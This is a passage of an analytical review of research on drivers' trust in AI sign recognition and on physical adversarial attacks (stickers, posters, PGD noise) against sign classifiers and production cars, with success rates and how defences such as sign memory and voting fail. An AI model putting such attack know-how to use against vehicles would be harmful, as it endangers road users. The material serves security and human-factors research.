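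These results should not be averaged because they measure different things. Under 25% of people would take over when shown the road patch, 60% accept the cone as valid, and 21% see a real sign in the DiffSign images. A low percentage means success for the attacker with the road patch and DiffSign, but failure with the cone. Garcia and colleagues asked instead about the AI's ability to read the sign.

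### Guessing what the machine saw

Psychologists have also tested how well people can guess a machine's mistakes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that had fooled a neural network and asked them to guess the network's label. Some images were abstract patterns that the network had classified as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel, some looked like television static, and some were handwritten digits with a few altered pixels. Each experiment in the table below began with 200 participants.

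Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the shares of participants who beat chance, which were high. They concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify images, and suggested that it might help defend against attacks. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and calculated how often the average participant agreed with the machine.

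| Task | Participants above chance (Zhou and Firestone) | Average agreement (Dujmović and colleagues) | Agreement by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Pattern: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Pattern: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Pattern: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
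| Static: match one of 8 images to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit: guess the machine's reading | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

The two columns differ so much because beating chance can be very easy. With 48 labels to choose from, a guesser matches the machine on one image in 48 on average. Anyone who matched it on two or more images out of 48 counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those who matched it on exactly one. Guessing produces two or more matches about 26% of the time and exactly one about 37% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues point out that even blindfolded participants would therefore have scored about 45% on this measure (26% plus half of 37%). None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on at least half of the images.

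People have a modest ability to notice the alterations. When they choose between two options without favouring either, their sensitivity is $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{share correct})$. The 74.2% correct gives a $d'$ of about 0.92 and the 61.6% about 0.42, both far below the 2.09 for telling DiffSign artwork from a real sign.

Dujmović and colleagues also ran new experiments to find out how people match the network's labels for these patterns. The network labelled one pattern, which contains a bright orange curve, a volcano. "Volcano" is easy to pick from among random labels because it fits the colour. The researchers instead offered it alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which suit an orange curve equally well. Across ten such images, agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, with chance at 25%. People seem to use colour and rough shape to rule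 out bad answers, while the network was more than 99% confident in a single label out of a thousand.

Agreement also depended on which images the researchers picked. It dropped below chance when Dujmović and colleagues replaced the most suggestive image in each category with the least suggestive one. They could also easily make images that fooled a network but that people could not decipher.

The altered digits in Zhou and Firestone's experiment are the closest match to a road sign. They mention the danger that a few changed pixels could make a car read a speed limit of 45 as 75. People agreed with the machine on 16% of digits, compared with 11.1% expected by chance, even though the changes affected up to 14% of the pixels. A driver would therefore be unlikely to guess what number the car had read.

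A driver only needs to suspect that the car has misread a sign, not know what number it read. The digit task did not test this, because participants already knew that the machine had made a mistake and had to choose something other than the obvious digit. On the road, the car almost always reads a sign the way a person would, and the driver has no indication of which sign is the exception. A closer test would have people judge which signs the car will misread in a mix of ordinary and altered ones, with their answers scored using $d'$.

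## How reliable drivers think the AI is when a sign is altered

Garcia and colleagues have run two surveys that come close to testing this. In both, people saw clean and altered road signs in the same session and rated how much they agreed that AI would classify each one correctly. The researchers did not tell them that any signs were altered. On average, participants in both surveys expected the AI to classify the altered signs correctly, but the results differ on whether visible markings made people less confident in the AI.

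### One stop sign and 205 students

For the first survey, published in 2022, Garcia and colleagues recruited 281 students at Old Dominion University in Virginia in exchange for course credit. They kept the 205 who passed both attention checks, which were questions that told the reader which answer to choose. Their average age was about 22, and roughly three-quarters were women.

The questions about the stop sign came near the end of the questionnaire, after 49 others, most of them about AI. The altered version was the same picture under a multicoloured transparent film that the attack algorithm had computed. For each version, students rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) how much they agreed with "I think this image shows a stop sign" and with a statement that "the current AI technology" would classify it as one.

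| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Clean sign | Altered sign | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own reading | 4.96 | 4.92 | 0.04 |
| AI's reading | 4.50 | 4.15 | 0.35 |

The students' rating of the AI fell much further than their rating of themselves. This difference between two differences, called an interaction, is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). A fall of 0.35 would result if about one student in three lowered their answer by one step. So some students sensed that the film makes the AI's task harder, although nobody had mentioned an attack.

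The scale may explain a small part of the contrast. Nearly all the students gave themselves a 5 for the clean sign, and a student who went from completely certain to almost certain would have ticked 5 both times.

The average of 4.15 could also include a fair amount of doubt. The published standard error implies that answers about the AI and the altered sign had a standard deviation of about 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the clean sign. In one hypothetical set of answers that fits the altered-sign figures, 48% of students strongly agree, 30% somewhat agree and 22% are neutral or disagree.

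### Eighty-eight images and 166 online workers

For the second survey, published in 2025, Garcia and colleagues used two pictures each of 11 kinds of sign, including stop, yield, lane reduction and roundabout. Every picture appeared in four versions: clean, with near-invisible PGD noise, with the visible markings of a physical attack, and with its pixels scrambled. The scrambled version was a control that neither people nor AI should be able to read.

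The researchers recruited 230 people on Mechanical Turk. They excluded 34 whom they suspected of using automated tools to fill in the survey, 16 who failed an attention check and 14 who had no driving licence. The remaining 166 were 37 years old on average, and 116 were men. Each person rated all 88 images twice on a scale from 1 to 7, in one block about their own reading and in another about the AI's. About half an hour of nearly identical questions separated a person's two ratings of the same image. The session took 55 minutes on average and paid $6.

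| Version of the image | Average rating, 1 to 7, self and AI combined |
| --- | --- |
| Clean | 6.16 |
| PGD noise | 6.16 |
| Visible markings | 6.15 |
| Scrambled | 2.54 |

Across all images, people rated themselves at 5.33 out of 7 and the AI at 5.18. Garcia and colleagues found no evidence that this gap depended on the version of the image (p = .341). If the gap was the same for every version, people rated the AI at about 6.1 for the visibly marked signs.

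Participants rated the AI as equally reliable on clean and PGD images, which is reasonable because even an expert on adversarial attacks could not see a difference between them. The ratings for images with visible markings are more informative, because participants could see the difference and still gave the same answers.

*Human Perception of AI Capabilities in Identifying Malicious Roadway Signs*, an earlier conference abstract by Garcia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), describes what appears to be the same design but reports slightly different results. Participants rated the AI below themselves on clean and visibly marked signs, though the effects were small. The difference on PGD signs was not statistically significant, which Garcia and colleagues took as evidence that people do not understand PGD attacks. But the gap could be about the same size for all three versions even if it is significant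 for only two, and the 2025 analysis suggests that it was. If the two publications share their data, the ratings date from 2021 or earlier, before the release of ChatGPT, and people's idea of "current AI technology" has probably changed since.

The 2025 paper's statistical analysis also seems to have counted each person's ratings of each kind of sign as a separate case. The paper reports 1,824 degrees of freedom, which is normally slightly less than the number of independent cases. The study had only 166 participants, but 166 people times 11 kinds of sign makes 1,826. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent makes chance differences look more statistically significant than they are.

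The gap between self and AI probably survives this problem. The standard deviation of people's average ratings was 0.55 for themselves and 0.66 for the AI. Counting each person once, and assuming that the two ratings were unrelated, the gap divided by its standard error is

$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{(0.55^2 + 0.66^2)/166}} \approx 2.2$$

A value above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance. The two ratings were probably related, which would make the value even larger. An inflated number of cases also wouldn't undermine the finding of no difference between clean and marked signs, since it would have made any difference easier to detect.

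The plain averages are a better guide than the reported effect sizes. Scrambling the image lowered ratings by 3.6 points on a seven-point scale, yet the paper reports an effect size of only 0.01 for image version. The analysis adjusted for how safety-critical people thought each sign was, and the software probably estimated the effect at a safety rating of zero, which is not on the scale.

### Why the markings mattered in only one survey

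A fall of 0.35 on a five-point scale is about 9% of the range, equivalent to about 0.53 on a seven-point scale. The 2025 averages combine drivers' ratings of the AI with their ratings of themselves, and the self-ratings barely fell in 2022. The same effect would therefore lower the combined 2025 average by about 0.29, but the actual fall was 0.01.

The gap between drivers' ratings of themselves and of the AI also shrank. In 2022 it was 0.46 for the clean sign, or about 0.69 on the longer scale, and in 2025 it was 0.15 across all images. A good explanation should account for both changes.

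The most likely explanation is that only the first survey invited students to compare clean and altered signs. The 2022 questionnaire lists the two versions of each sign consecutively, under the same statement. A student who has just rated the AI on a clean sign and then sees it under a coloured film has an obvious reason to consider what difference the film makes. In 2025 the images came in random order, so a marked yield sign might follow a clean speed limit sign. The scrambled images probably contributed too, because a legible sign with some marks on it looks fine next to a jumble of pixels.

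If this is right, a marked sign would worry drivers less than the 2022 survey results suggest, because drivers have no clean copy to compare it with.

Fatigue may also have made the 2025 answers less accurate, as Garcia and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that participants were paying attention because the participants rated clean signs high and scrambled ones low, but people can tell those apart at a glance. Some of the ratings do look careless. People rated their own reading of clean signs at about 6.2 out of 7, although each statement correctly named the sign in the picture. The students' 4.96 out of 5 is equivalent to 6.9 on the same scale. Some of the 2025 signs were less familiar than a stop sign, which may partly explain the lower ratings.

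Careless answers pull average ratings towards the middle of the scale, and the scrambled images can be used to estimate roughly how strongly. The average ratings of clean and scrambled images differed by 3.6 points out of a possible 6, or 60%. If carelessness had shrunk every difference to 60% of its true size, the expected fall of 0.29 points would still have been about 0.17, so fatigue alone is unlikely to have removed it.

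The samples also differed, in that the online workers were older and mostly men, and they trusted AI in general more than the students did (4.89 compared with 4.30, on similar seven-point scales). But they did not rate the AI higher on clean signs. Their rating was about 6.1, while the students' 4.50 is equivalent to about 6.3 on the workers' longer scale. Greater trust doesn't obviously explain why markings that troubled some students made no difference to the workers.

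The change of scale is the least likely cause, because a small fall should be easier to record on a seven-point scale than on a five-point one. Randomly assigning people from the same population to the short or long format would show how much the format matters.

### Trust, knowledge and confidence at the wheel

Both surveys also asked about trust in AI, and the 2022 survey added questions on knowledge and understanding. The table shows how these measures correlated among the students. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives roughly the share of the variation two measures have in common.

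| 2022 survey | Trust in AI in general | Trust in AI in driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reported understanding of AI | .39 | .36 |
| Self-reported understanding of AI in driving | .39 | .41 |
| Knowledge of AI | .18 | .14 (not significant) |
| Knowledge of AI in driving | .28 | .19 |
| AI's rating on the clean sign | .30 | Not significant |
| AI's rating on the altered sign | Not significant | .27 |

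Students who had more trust in driving AI also expected it to do better at reading the altered sign, but the correlation was only .27, so the two measures share about 7% of their variation. Many students with little trust in driving AI must still have expected it to read the sign.

Students reported their own understanding of AI. The knowledge section was more like a quiz, asking which products require AI and including some that don't, such as electric toothbrushes and snack vending machines. Reported understanding was practically unrelated to knowledge of where AI is used, with correlations of −.12 for AI in general and .06 for AI in driving.

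Streetsblog's *Study* (2021) reports that only 37% of the drivers surveyed correctly understood what an autonomous car can do. Those who claimed to know "a great deal" about such cars were less likely to answer correctly.

Neither understanding nor knowledge of AI was significantly related to how reliable drivers rated the AI on the altered sign. This makes sense, because someone can know that a voice assistant uses AI without knowing that a coloured film can make a sign classifier fail. Understanding was associated with higher trust, as Garcia and colleagues had predicted, but part of that association may come from the wording of the trust section. It included the statement "I am familiar with AI in general", which comes close to measuring understanding again.

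Knowledge of a system's specific limits might matter more than general knowledge of AI. But results are also mixed on whether drivers who know more about those limits trust the system less or rely on it less, according to DeGuzman's (2023) thesis on driver assistance.

In the 2025 survey, trust in AI in general correlated with people's ratings of the AI (.43) and with their ratings of themselves (.33). Trusting AI should not make anyone better at recognising a yield sign, so the second correlation could come from how people use the rating scale. Some people tick 7 whenever they agree and others tick 6, and the first group will score higher on trust and on every legible sign. Trust in AI in driving looks less affected by this, because it correlated with people's ratings of the AI (.28) but hardly with their ratings of themselves (.08).

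The surveys give little support to the idea that drivers who are confident in their own driving rely less on the AI. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for including human factors in the analysis of adversarial attacks, suggests this in a stop-sign example, where experienced drivers may be less inclined to rely on the AI and unsure drivers more inclined to defer to it. In the 2022 survey, driving confidence correlated negatively with trust in driving AI (−.13), but the correlation was not statistically significant. In the 2025 survey, more confident drivers rated both themselves and the AI higher on every legible version of the signs. Neither result measures reliance in a car, so confident drivers could still rely on the AI less when driving.

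Participants in the 2025 study also rated how safety-critical each sign was. They rated both themselves and the AI higher on signs they considered more critical, except when the image was scrambled. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may expect AI to focus on important signs, but argue that computer vision processes all signs alike. A real classifier may still be better at the signs that appear most often in its training images.

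Their alternative explanation is that people see critical signs more often and know them better. This fits the data better, because the trend was the same when people rated themselves as when they rated the AI, and a belief about how AI works should affect only the AI's ratings. A habit of ticking 7 for any kind of agreement would also produce the trend. Only 12 of the roughly 1,800 safety ratings were below 3, so the results provide almost no evidence about signs that people consider unimportant.

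### Why people might expect the AI to cope

The perfect automation schema, which Garcia and colleagues proposed in 2022, fits the ratings poorly. Someone who expects machines to be nearly perfect should give the AI top marks at least on a clean stop sign, but the students rated it clearly below themselves even on that sign. Neither survey measured this expectation directly, although psychologists have studied how people differ in it.

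The 2025 ratings fit better with the idea that people assume the AI sees as they do, because participants' ratings of the AI rose and fell with their ratings of themselves. But tired participants could have produced the same pattern by judging the picture and paying little attention to whether the statement was about themselves or the AI.

The students' answers suggest a modified version, in which people think of the AI as a person with slightly worse eyesight. This person would read a clean sign slightly less well than the participant, have more trouble with a coloured film, and fail completely on scrambled pixels. The idea works for fog, distance and dirt, which make signs harder to read for both people and cameras, but not for changes an attacker chose to mislead a network.

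Unlike Zhou and Firestone's participants, the people in these surveys had no hint that a network had made a mistake, and the task did not prompt them to think about how a classifier could fail.

Ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right. The 2025 survey included a comment box with each image, but few people wrote anything substantial, and it had no question about whether they had noticed the markings. Some may have overlooked the markings or thought them irrelevant, which is a different mistake from believing that AI can read a sign correctly despite them. The same group has since run a think-aloud study of altered signs, which is better suited to the question because participants explain their ratings as they give them.

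Interviews are also useful because they can reach drivers who have had reason to think about how their cars work. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 US drivers of semi-autonomous cars and found that they develop sophisticated folk theories to explain why their own cars behave unexpectedly. Most survey participants have probably never had a reason to form a theory of how a car reads signs, so their ratings may be opinions they made up on the spot.

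### From agreement to overestimation

Both surveys compare people's ratings with the attacked classifiers' 0% accuracy, so an average well above the midpoint is clearly too high. The exact average is less informative because drivers rated their agreement with a statement rather than estimating a probability. One driver may tick "somewhat agree" for a 60% chance that the AI reads the sign, and another may tick it for 90%. Converting 4.15 out of 5 into 79% assumes that each step on the scale represents an equal increase in probability, and neither survey tested whether people use the scale that way.

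Using the bottom of the scale as the baseline is also unfair because careless and uncertain answers can only raise the average above it. The scrambled images averaged 2.54 out of 7, even though nobody should be able to read them. This may be partly because scrambling keeps the colours, and red and white pixels still suggest a stop sign. Either way, 2.54 is a fairer baseline than 1, and the marked signs still scored 3.6 points above it.

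By the same reasoning, the students underestimated the AI on the clean sign. Garcia and colleagues report 100% classifier accuracy on that image, but the students rated the AI below the top of the scale. A student who answered "somewhat agree" both times would have underestimated the AI on the clean sign and overestimated it on the altered one. That student needs to know which signs the AI is likely to misread, because general advice to trust AI less would make the underestimate worse while correcting the overestimate.

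Both surveys also left "current AI technology" undefined. Li (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust in Human-Vehicle*, cites earlier work showing that users are not sensitive to a system's reliability unless they get an accurate description of it or feedback on it. The survey participants had neither. For drivers, the relevant standard is how well actual cars read altered signs, which UC Irvine (2025) says its researchers have tested in top-selling brands.

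Garcia and colleagues also infer overtrust from these ratings. A simulator study of Level 3 driving, funded by one of the same grants and listed in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, is a reason to be cautious about this inference. Participants read descriptions that made the system sound either highly capable or not very capable, then completed three simulated drives with different patterns of errors. Their initial expectations had no significant effect on how they responded to takeover requests or on their overall trust, which followed the system's actual performance.

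If this holds outside the simulator, the first impression that a survey records may not last long once someone uses the car. A driver whose car reads thousands of ordinary signs correctly will learn to trust it on signs, but may never see how it handles an altered one, so that trust may be misplaced in an attack.

The general finding does not rest on this group alone, since Zhang and colleagues also report that people overestimate AI under attack.

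### A calibration gap in numbers

Asking for probabilities would make the size of the error measurable. Suppose each driver answers the question "Out of 100 approaches to this sign, in how many will this car read it correctly?" If $p_i$ is the answer of driver $i$ as a proportion, $n$ is the number of drivers and $a$ is the car's measured accuracy on the same sign, the calibration gap is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - a$$

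The gap is drivers' average estimate of the AI's accuracy minus its measured accuracy. A positive gap means drivers overestimate the AI, and a negative gap means they underestimate it. Suppose five drivers look at an altered stop sign and estimate the AI's accuracy at 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, an average of 70%. Engineers then drive the car past the sign 40 times, and the AI reads it correctly 10 times, an accuracy of 25%. The gap is 70 − 25 = 45 percentage points.

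The car succeeded in 10 of 40 independent approaches, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 14% to 40%, so the drivers' average estimate could be 30 to 56 points too high. A survey with thousands of participants would not narrow that range, because it comes from the small number of test drives.

The invented figures below apply the same calculation to other cases.

| Sign and system | Drivers' average estimate | Measured accuracy | Gap in points |
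| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean sign, car A | 85% | 98% | −13 |
| Altered sign, car A | 70% | 25% | +45 |
| Altered sign, research classifier | 70% | 0% | +70 |
| Altered sign, car B | 70% | 90% | −20 |

Drivers underestimate car A's accuracy when the sign is unaltered and overestimate it when the sign is altered. Altering the sign lowers their estimate by 15 points, while the car's accuracy drops by 73. The two rows for car A should be kept separate, because averaging them gives a gap of +16, which looks like mild optimism and hides the opposite errors.

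In the last three rows the drivers believe exactly the same thing, and only the system changes.

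## How often physical attacks fool real vehicles

In both driver surveys, Garcia and colleagues used a 0% accuracy figure from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The figure matches some of that paper's experiments, but those experiments used small research networks, and production cars have resisted most of the attacks in later tests.

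### Where the 0% comes from

Eykholt and colleagues trained a small network, LISA-CNN, to sort pictures of road signs into the 17 most common types in a US dataset. It labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly. They then used their full access to the network's weights to design changes to a stop sign that would make the network label it as a 45 mph speed limit. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away and cropped the photographs by hand, so the network never had to find the sign in a scene.

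They also attacked a second network, GTSRB-CNN, trained mostly on German signs. Its target label was a speed limit of 80.

| Change to the stop sign | Network | Labelled as the attacker's target | Labelled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
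| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

LISA-CNN read the sign correctly 0% of the time with the poster or the art stickers, and 27% of the time with the graffiti stickers. That 27% would help little on the road, because all four correct readings came from within 10 feet of the sign, and the network misread it every time from 15 feet and beyond.

The art stickers also worked when Eykholt and colleagues filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph. LISA-CNN labelled it as the speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It may have misread some of the other frames too, because the rate counts only the attacker's target label.

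Researchers disputed early on whether the result would carry over to cars. A car needs a detector, which finds signs in a whole scene, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites work from 2017 in which these stickers did not fool the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues had deliberately studied only classifiers, but they later extended the method to a detector.

The surveys also apply the 0% figure beyond what was tested. Garcia and colleagues used the algorithm to make their own altered pictures, and neither survey reports running them through a network. In 2025 Garcia and colleagues applied the 0% to 11 kinds of sign, but Eykholt and colleagues had attacked only one of these, the stop sign. A network would probably misread most of the pictures if the attacker knew its weights, but nobody has published the exact rate.

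### Tests on production cars

An attacker who cannot inspect a car's software has to design the attack on another neural network and hope that it also works on the car. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman report what they believe was the first such success against a production car. They displayed about 1,500 altered speed limit signs on a television in front of a camera and kept roughly 100 that fooled a second network from more than 90% of the viewing positions. They then chose a smaller set by hand and printed it at full size. On a test track, at 30 to 70 km/h, around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car.

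That 40% is a share of signs that had already passed two rounds of selection, so a randomly chosen design would probably do worse. Morgulis and colleagues counted a success if the car reported the attacker's number or if its sign recognition froze, which it sometimes did for about a minute. They counted a failure if the car didn't react to the sign at all, even though an attacker trying to hide a sign would want that result.

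*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes the largest test of commercial cars. The researchers tried to hide signs from four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits. The researchers rebuilt three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and designed each on two research networks. This gave 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign, and they tested each one in three drives past the sign.

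The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for the same attacks transferred between research networks. One attack with a reported rate of 89.8% failed against all four cars.

Two of the 12 stop-sign combinations worked, both against the same car, and none of the 18 speed-limit combinations did. The speed-limit result matters more for a Level 3 system restricted to highways, but the test used a 25 mph sign and cars with driver-assistance features rather than Level 3 systems.

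The test conditions were also narrow. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. They ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Probably few of the 28 combinations that failed would work that often, because none of their 84 runs succeeded. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of US cars sold with sign recognition in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

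In announcing the research, UC Irvine said that stickers on stop or speed limit signs can confuse self-driving vehicles and cause "unpredictable and possibly hazardous operations". In tests on commercial cars, the stickers hid stop signs from one car model and never hid a speed limit sign. The researchers recorded whether the car displayed the sign but didn't test what an automated car would have done next.

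In both the 2019 and 2024 tests, a given sign tended to work on a given car either nearly every time or not at all. Morgulis and colleagues saw the same reactions on almost every lap, and every combination in the later study scored 0% or 100%. An overall rate of 6.67% therefore means that most attacks do nothing to most cars and a few work reliably on one, not that each car misses one altered sign in 15.

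### Why some cars remember signs

Wang and colleagues think sign memory is one major reason for the low success rate. To test this, they held up a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars responded in every run as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking would have dropped the sign after about three seconds.

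The system keeps a detected sign in memory until the car passes the sign's location, however long that takes. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published attacks to account for this memory, some fell from roughly 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, however. The car without a memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that both attacks defeated had one. Differences between the research networks and the cars' own software must account for much of the result.

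Memory helps attacks that show the car a false sign, such as DiffSign, so a low success rate at hiding signs is not evidence that the same car would resist a false one.

### From a wrong label to a wrong manoeuvre

A car's software usually combines several readings before it acts. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify only some of the frames and take a majority vote. Suppose the car takes five readings, and the attack has the same chance of fooling each one, independent of the others.

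| How the car combines five readings | Attack fools 85% of readings | Attack fools 30% of readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 97% | 16% |
| Memory, attacker hides a real sign | 44% | 0.2% |
| Memory, attacker shows a false sign | Over 99.9% | 83% |

The percentages in the table are the attacker's chance of success. Taking a majority vote across readings makes a weak attack less likely to succeed but a strong one more likely to. Real readings are not independent, so the actual benefit of voting would be smaller.

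A map is less useful for a temporary speed limit at roadworks than for a permanent stop sign, because the map may not include the temporary limit. The software also needs a rule for when the map and camera disagree. If it always uses the camera's reading because signs change, the map gives no protection against a false reading.

Radar and lidar help little in reading a sign, since the letters are paint on a flat surface, but they are much more useful for judging the distance to the car ahead, which a camera can get badly wrong. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the camera network of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, on recorded video. When the car ahead was within 20 metres, the strongest attack shifted the estimated distance by an average of 34 metres, compared with 0.3 metres for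 random noise. Radar measures the distance directly, so comparing its reading with the camera's estimate should reveal an error that large.

The same attack was much less effective against stop signs. A widely used detector still found 89% of them, compared with 61% under a simpler attack and 63% under random noise. Random noise did nearly as much damage as the simpler attack, so much of that attack's effect probably came from poor image quality. All of these tests digitally altered stored images, so the results apply to the networks and not to cars on the road.

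Filtering the image before the network processes it can reduce errors or introduce new ones. Randomly resizing and padding the video frames cut the 34-metre error to 5 metres. But for cars 60 to 80 metres ahead, the average error under attack was 21 metres with this filtering and 8 metres without it.

Planning software can also reject an implausible sign reading, such as a 30 km/h limit on an open stretch of motorway. A car following another will usually slow down when the one in front does, however it read the sign. If a car does run a stop sign, harm still depends on whether anyone is crossing.

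These protections are less effective together when an attack can defeat several of them through one shared weakness. Suppose three checks each catch 80% of misreadings. If they fail independently, only 0.8% of misreadings get past all three. If a shared weakness defeats all three in 10% of cases, and they fail independently in the rest, about 11% get through. Adding a fourth check with the same weakness would hardly change that.

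Checks on a perception system can share the same weaknesses. Every frame shows the same sticker, so a vote across frames combines readings with the same fault. Low sun or fog can impair all the camera-based checks at once, and Wang and colleagues tested only in sunny weather that didn't include such conditions. A map that carmakers update from passing cars' cameras could include the same false sign. Adding a second sensor doesn't guarantee protection either, because an attacker can design an object to fool both, as with the altered traffic cone that fooled camera and lidar.

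The freeze that Morgulis and colleagues observed would leave a car at 70 km/h without sign recognition for more than a kilometre. Unlike a wrong speed limit, this failure need not go undetected, because a car can check whether a component is still responding.

An attack on lane keeping can cause a wrong manoeuvre more directly, because the network's output feeds the steering. Morgulis and colleagues mention research by Tencent's Keen Security Lab suggesting that stickers on the road might create a false lane for a Tesla. At that time nobody had demonstrated this attack in real driving conditions.

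Researchers staged all of the attacks described here, so the success rates measure what an attacker could achieve but not how often anyone attempts an attack on a public road. Real cases would be hard to count because a successful attack may look like ordinary graffiti, and an investigator would have to link the car's error to marks on a sign that may since have been cleaned or replaced.

### One belief against several measurements

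Suppose a driver thinks a car will read an altered sign correctly 80% of the time. That number is hypothetical, but the measured accuracies below come from Eykholt and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues. For the cars, "correct" means the car displayed the sign when it should have.

| What the driver's 80% is compared with | Measured accuracy | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LISA-CNN, art stickers | 0% | +80 |
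| LISA-CNN, graffiti stickers | 27% | +53 |
| The one vulnerable car, all six stop-sign attacks | 67% | +13 |
| Four cars, the attack by Eykholt and colleagues only | 90% | −10 |
| Four cars, all 30 combinations | 93% | −13 |
| The vulnerable car, either sticker that worked | 0% | +80 |

The fourth row is the closest available check on the surveys, because Garcia and colleagues made their pictures with the same algorithm. Under this attack, the driver's belief about reliability is far too optimistic for LISA-CNN but slightly too pessimistic for the four production cars. The match is imperfect because Wang and colleagues used the algorithm to hide signs, while Garcia and colleagues used it to get them mislabelled.

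The conclusion that drivers overestimate AI is therefore well supported for the research classifier and unproven for the cars people drive. But the averages for the four cars depend on which attacks the researchers tried. An attacker could rent a car of the right model and test stickers until one works, much as Morgulis and colleagues selected their signs. The last row would then apply to drivers of that model. A driver can't tell by looking at a sign whether its sticker is one of the few that work.

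## How driving experience shapes the reading of an attack

Drivers who can't tell whether a sticker is dangerous have to rely on what they already know about roads and cars. Zhang and colleagues think this knowledge can mislead them because drivers match an altered scene to something they have experienced on the road, such as an icy patch or a sloppy stop, and so never consider an attack. The researchers base this on a survey that asked the same drivers about a road-surface attack and a stop-sign attack.

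### The survey

The participants were 100 licensed US car owners, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Of the 100, 88 had never driven an automated vehicle and 37 had never used driver-assistance functions.

They began by rating six statements about AI in driving, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). They then saw four images, without being told about any tampering: a stop sign with and without adversarial markings, and a local road with and without the dirty patch. For each image they rated how well they themselves could make out the sign or lane lines, how well "the current AI system" would do so, and whether a human driver and the AI would each drive there safely.

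Each participant then watched one of two simulated drives, assigned at random and each about 11 seconds long. In the dirty-road video, which 43 people saw, the car keeps to its lane for five seconds, reaches the patch, veers left and hits an oncoming truck. In the stop-sign video, which 57 people saw, the car fails to recognise the altered sign and overshoots it without being hit. Participants described what had happened, said what information the car should have given, and rated the car's behaviour. At the end they rated the six opening statements again.

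### What people saw in the images

The table gives the test statistic, F, for each effect on the image ratings. The number in brackets is the effect size, which is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. With 100 people, it equals the square root of F, divided by 10. A row with a "×" shows an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

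| What the ratings depended on | Detecting the sign or lane lines | Driving safely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean or altered image | 336.3 (1.83) | 275.1 (1.66) |
| Human or AI | 36.2 (0.60) | 110.9 (1.05) |
| Human or AI × clean or altered | No significant effect reported | 31.6 (0.56) |
| Sign or road × clean or altered | 26.3 (0.51) | 52.0 (0.72) |
| Sign or road × human or AI | 7.3 (0.27) | No significant effect reported |
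| All three together | 15.2 (0.39) | 9.0 (0.30) |

Altering the image had by far the largest effect. If the differences between people follow a bell curve, an effect size of 1.83 means that about 97% of participants gave the altered images lower detection ratings than the clean ones. Garcia and colleagues found a much weaker reaction in both of their surveys. Participants here saw the clean and altered versions of each scene close together, so the result fits the suspicion that people mark down an altered sign mainly when they can compare it with a clean one.

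Participants also rated the AI below humans, by a wider margin for driving than for detection. The two margins aren't quite comparable, because the detection statements compared the AI with the participant, while the driving statements compared it with "a human driver".

The three-way interaction is the main evidence for what Zhang and colleagues call overestimation. On clean images, participants thought the AI would detect both the stop sign and the lane lines less well than they did. On altered images, they still thought the AI would do worse on the stop sign, but they expected it to do about as well as they did on the dirty road. Participants' average ratings of the AI on altered images also stayed above 4, the midpoint of the scale.

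The wording could explain part of this. To give their own view, participants rated whether the image shows the lane lines "clearly", but they rated only whether the AI would detect them. A stain can make lines less clear without making them hard to find, so the wording alone could lower the self-rating to the AI's level. Neither the stop-sign nor the driving statements contain such a word, but the driving statements still show a similar, weaker interaction, so the wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

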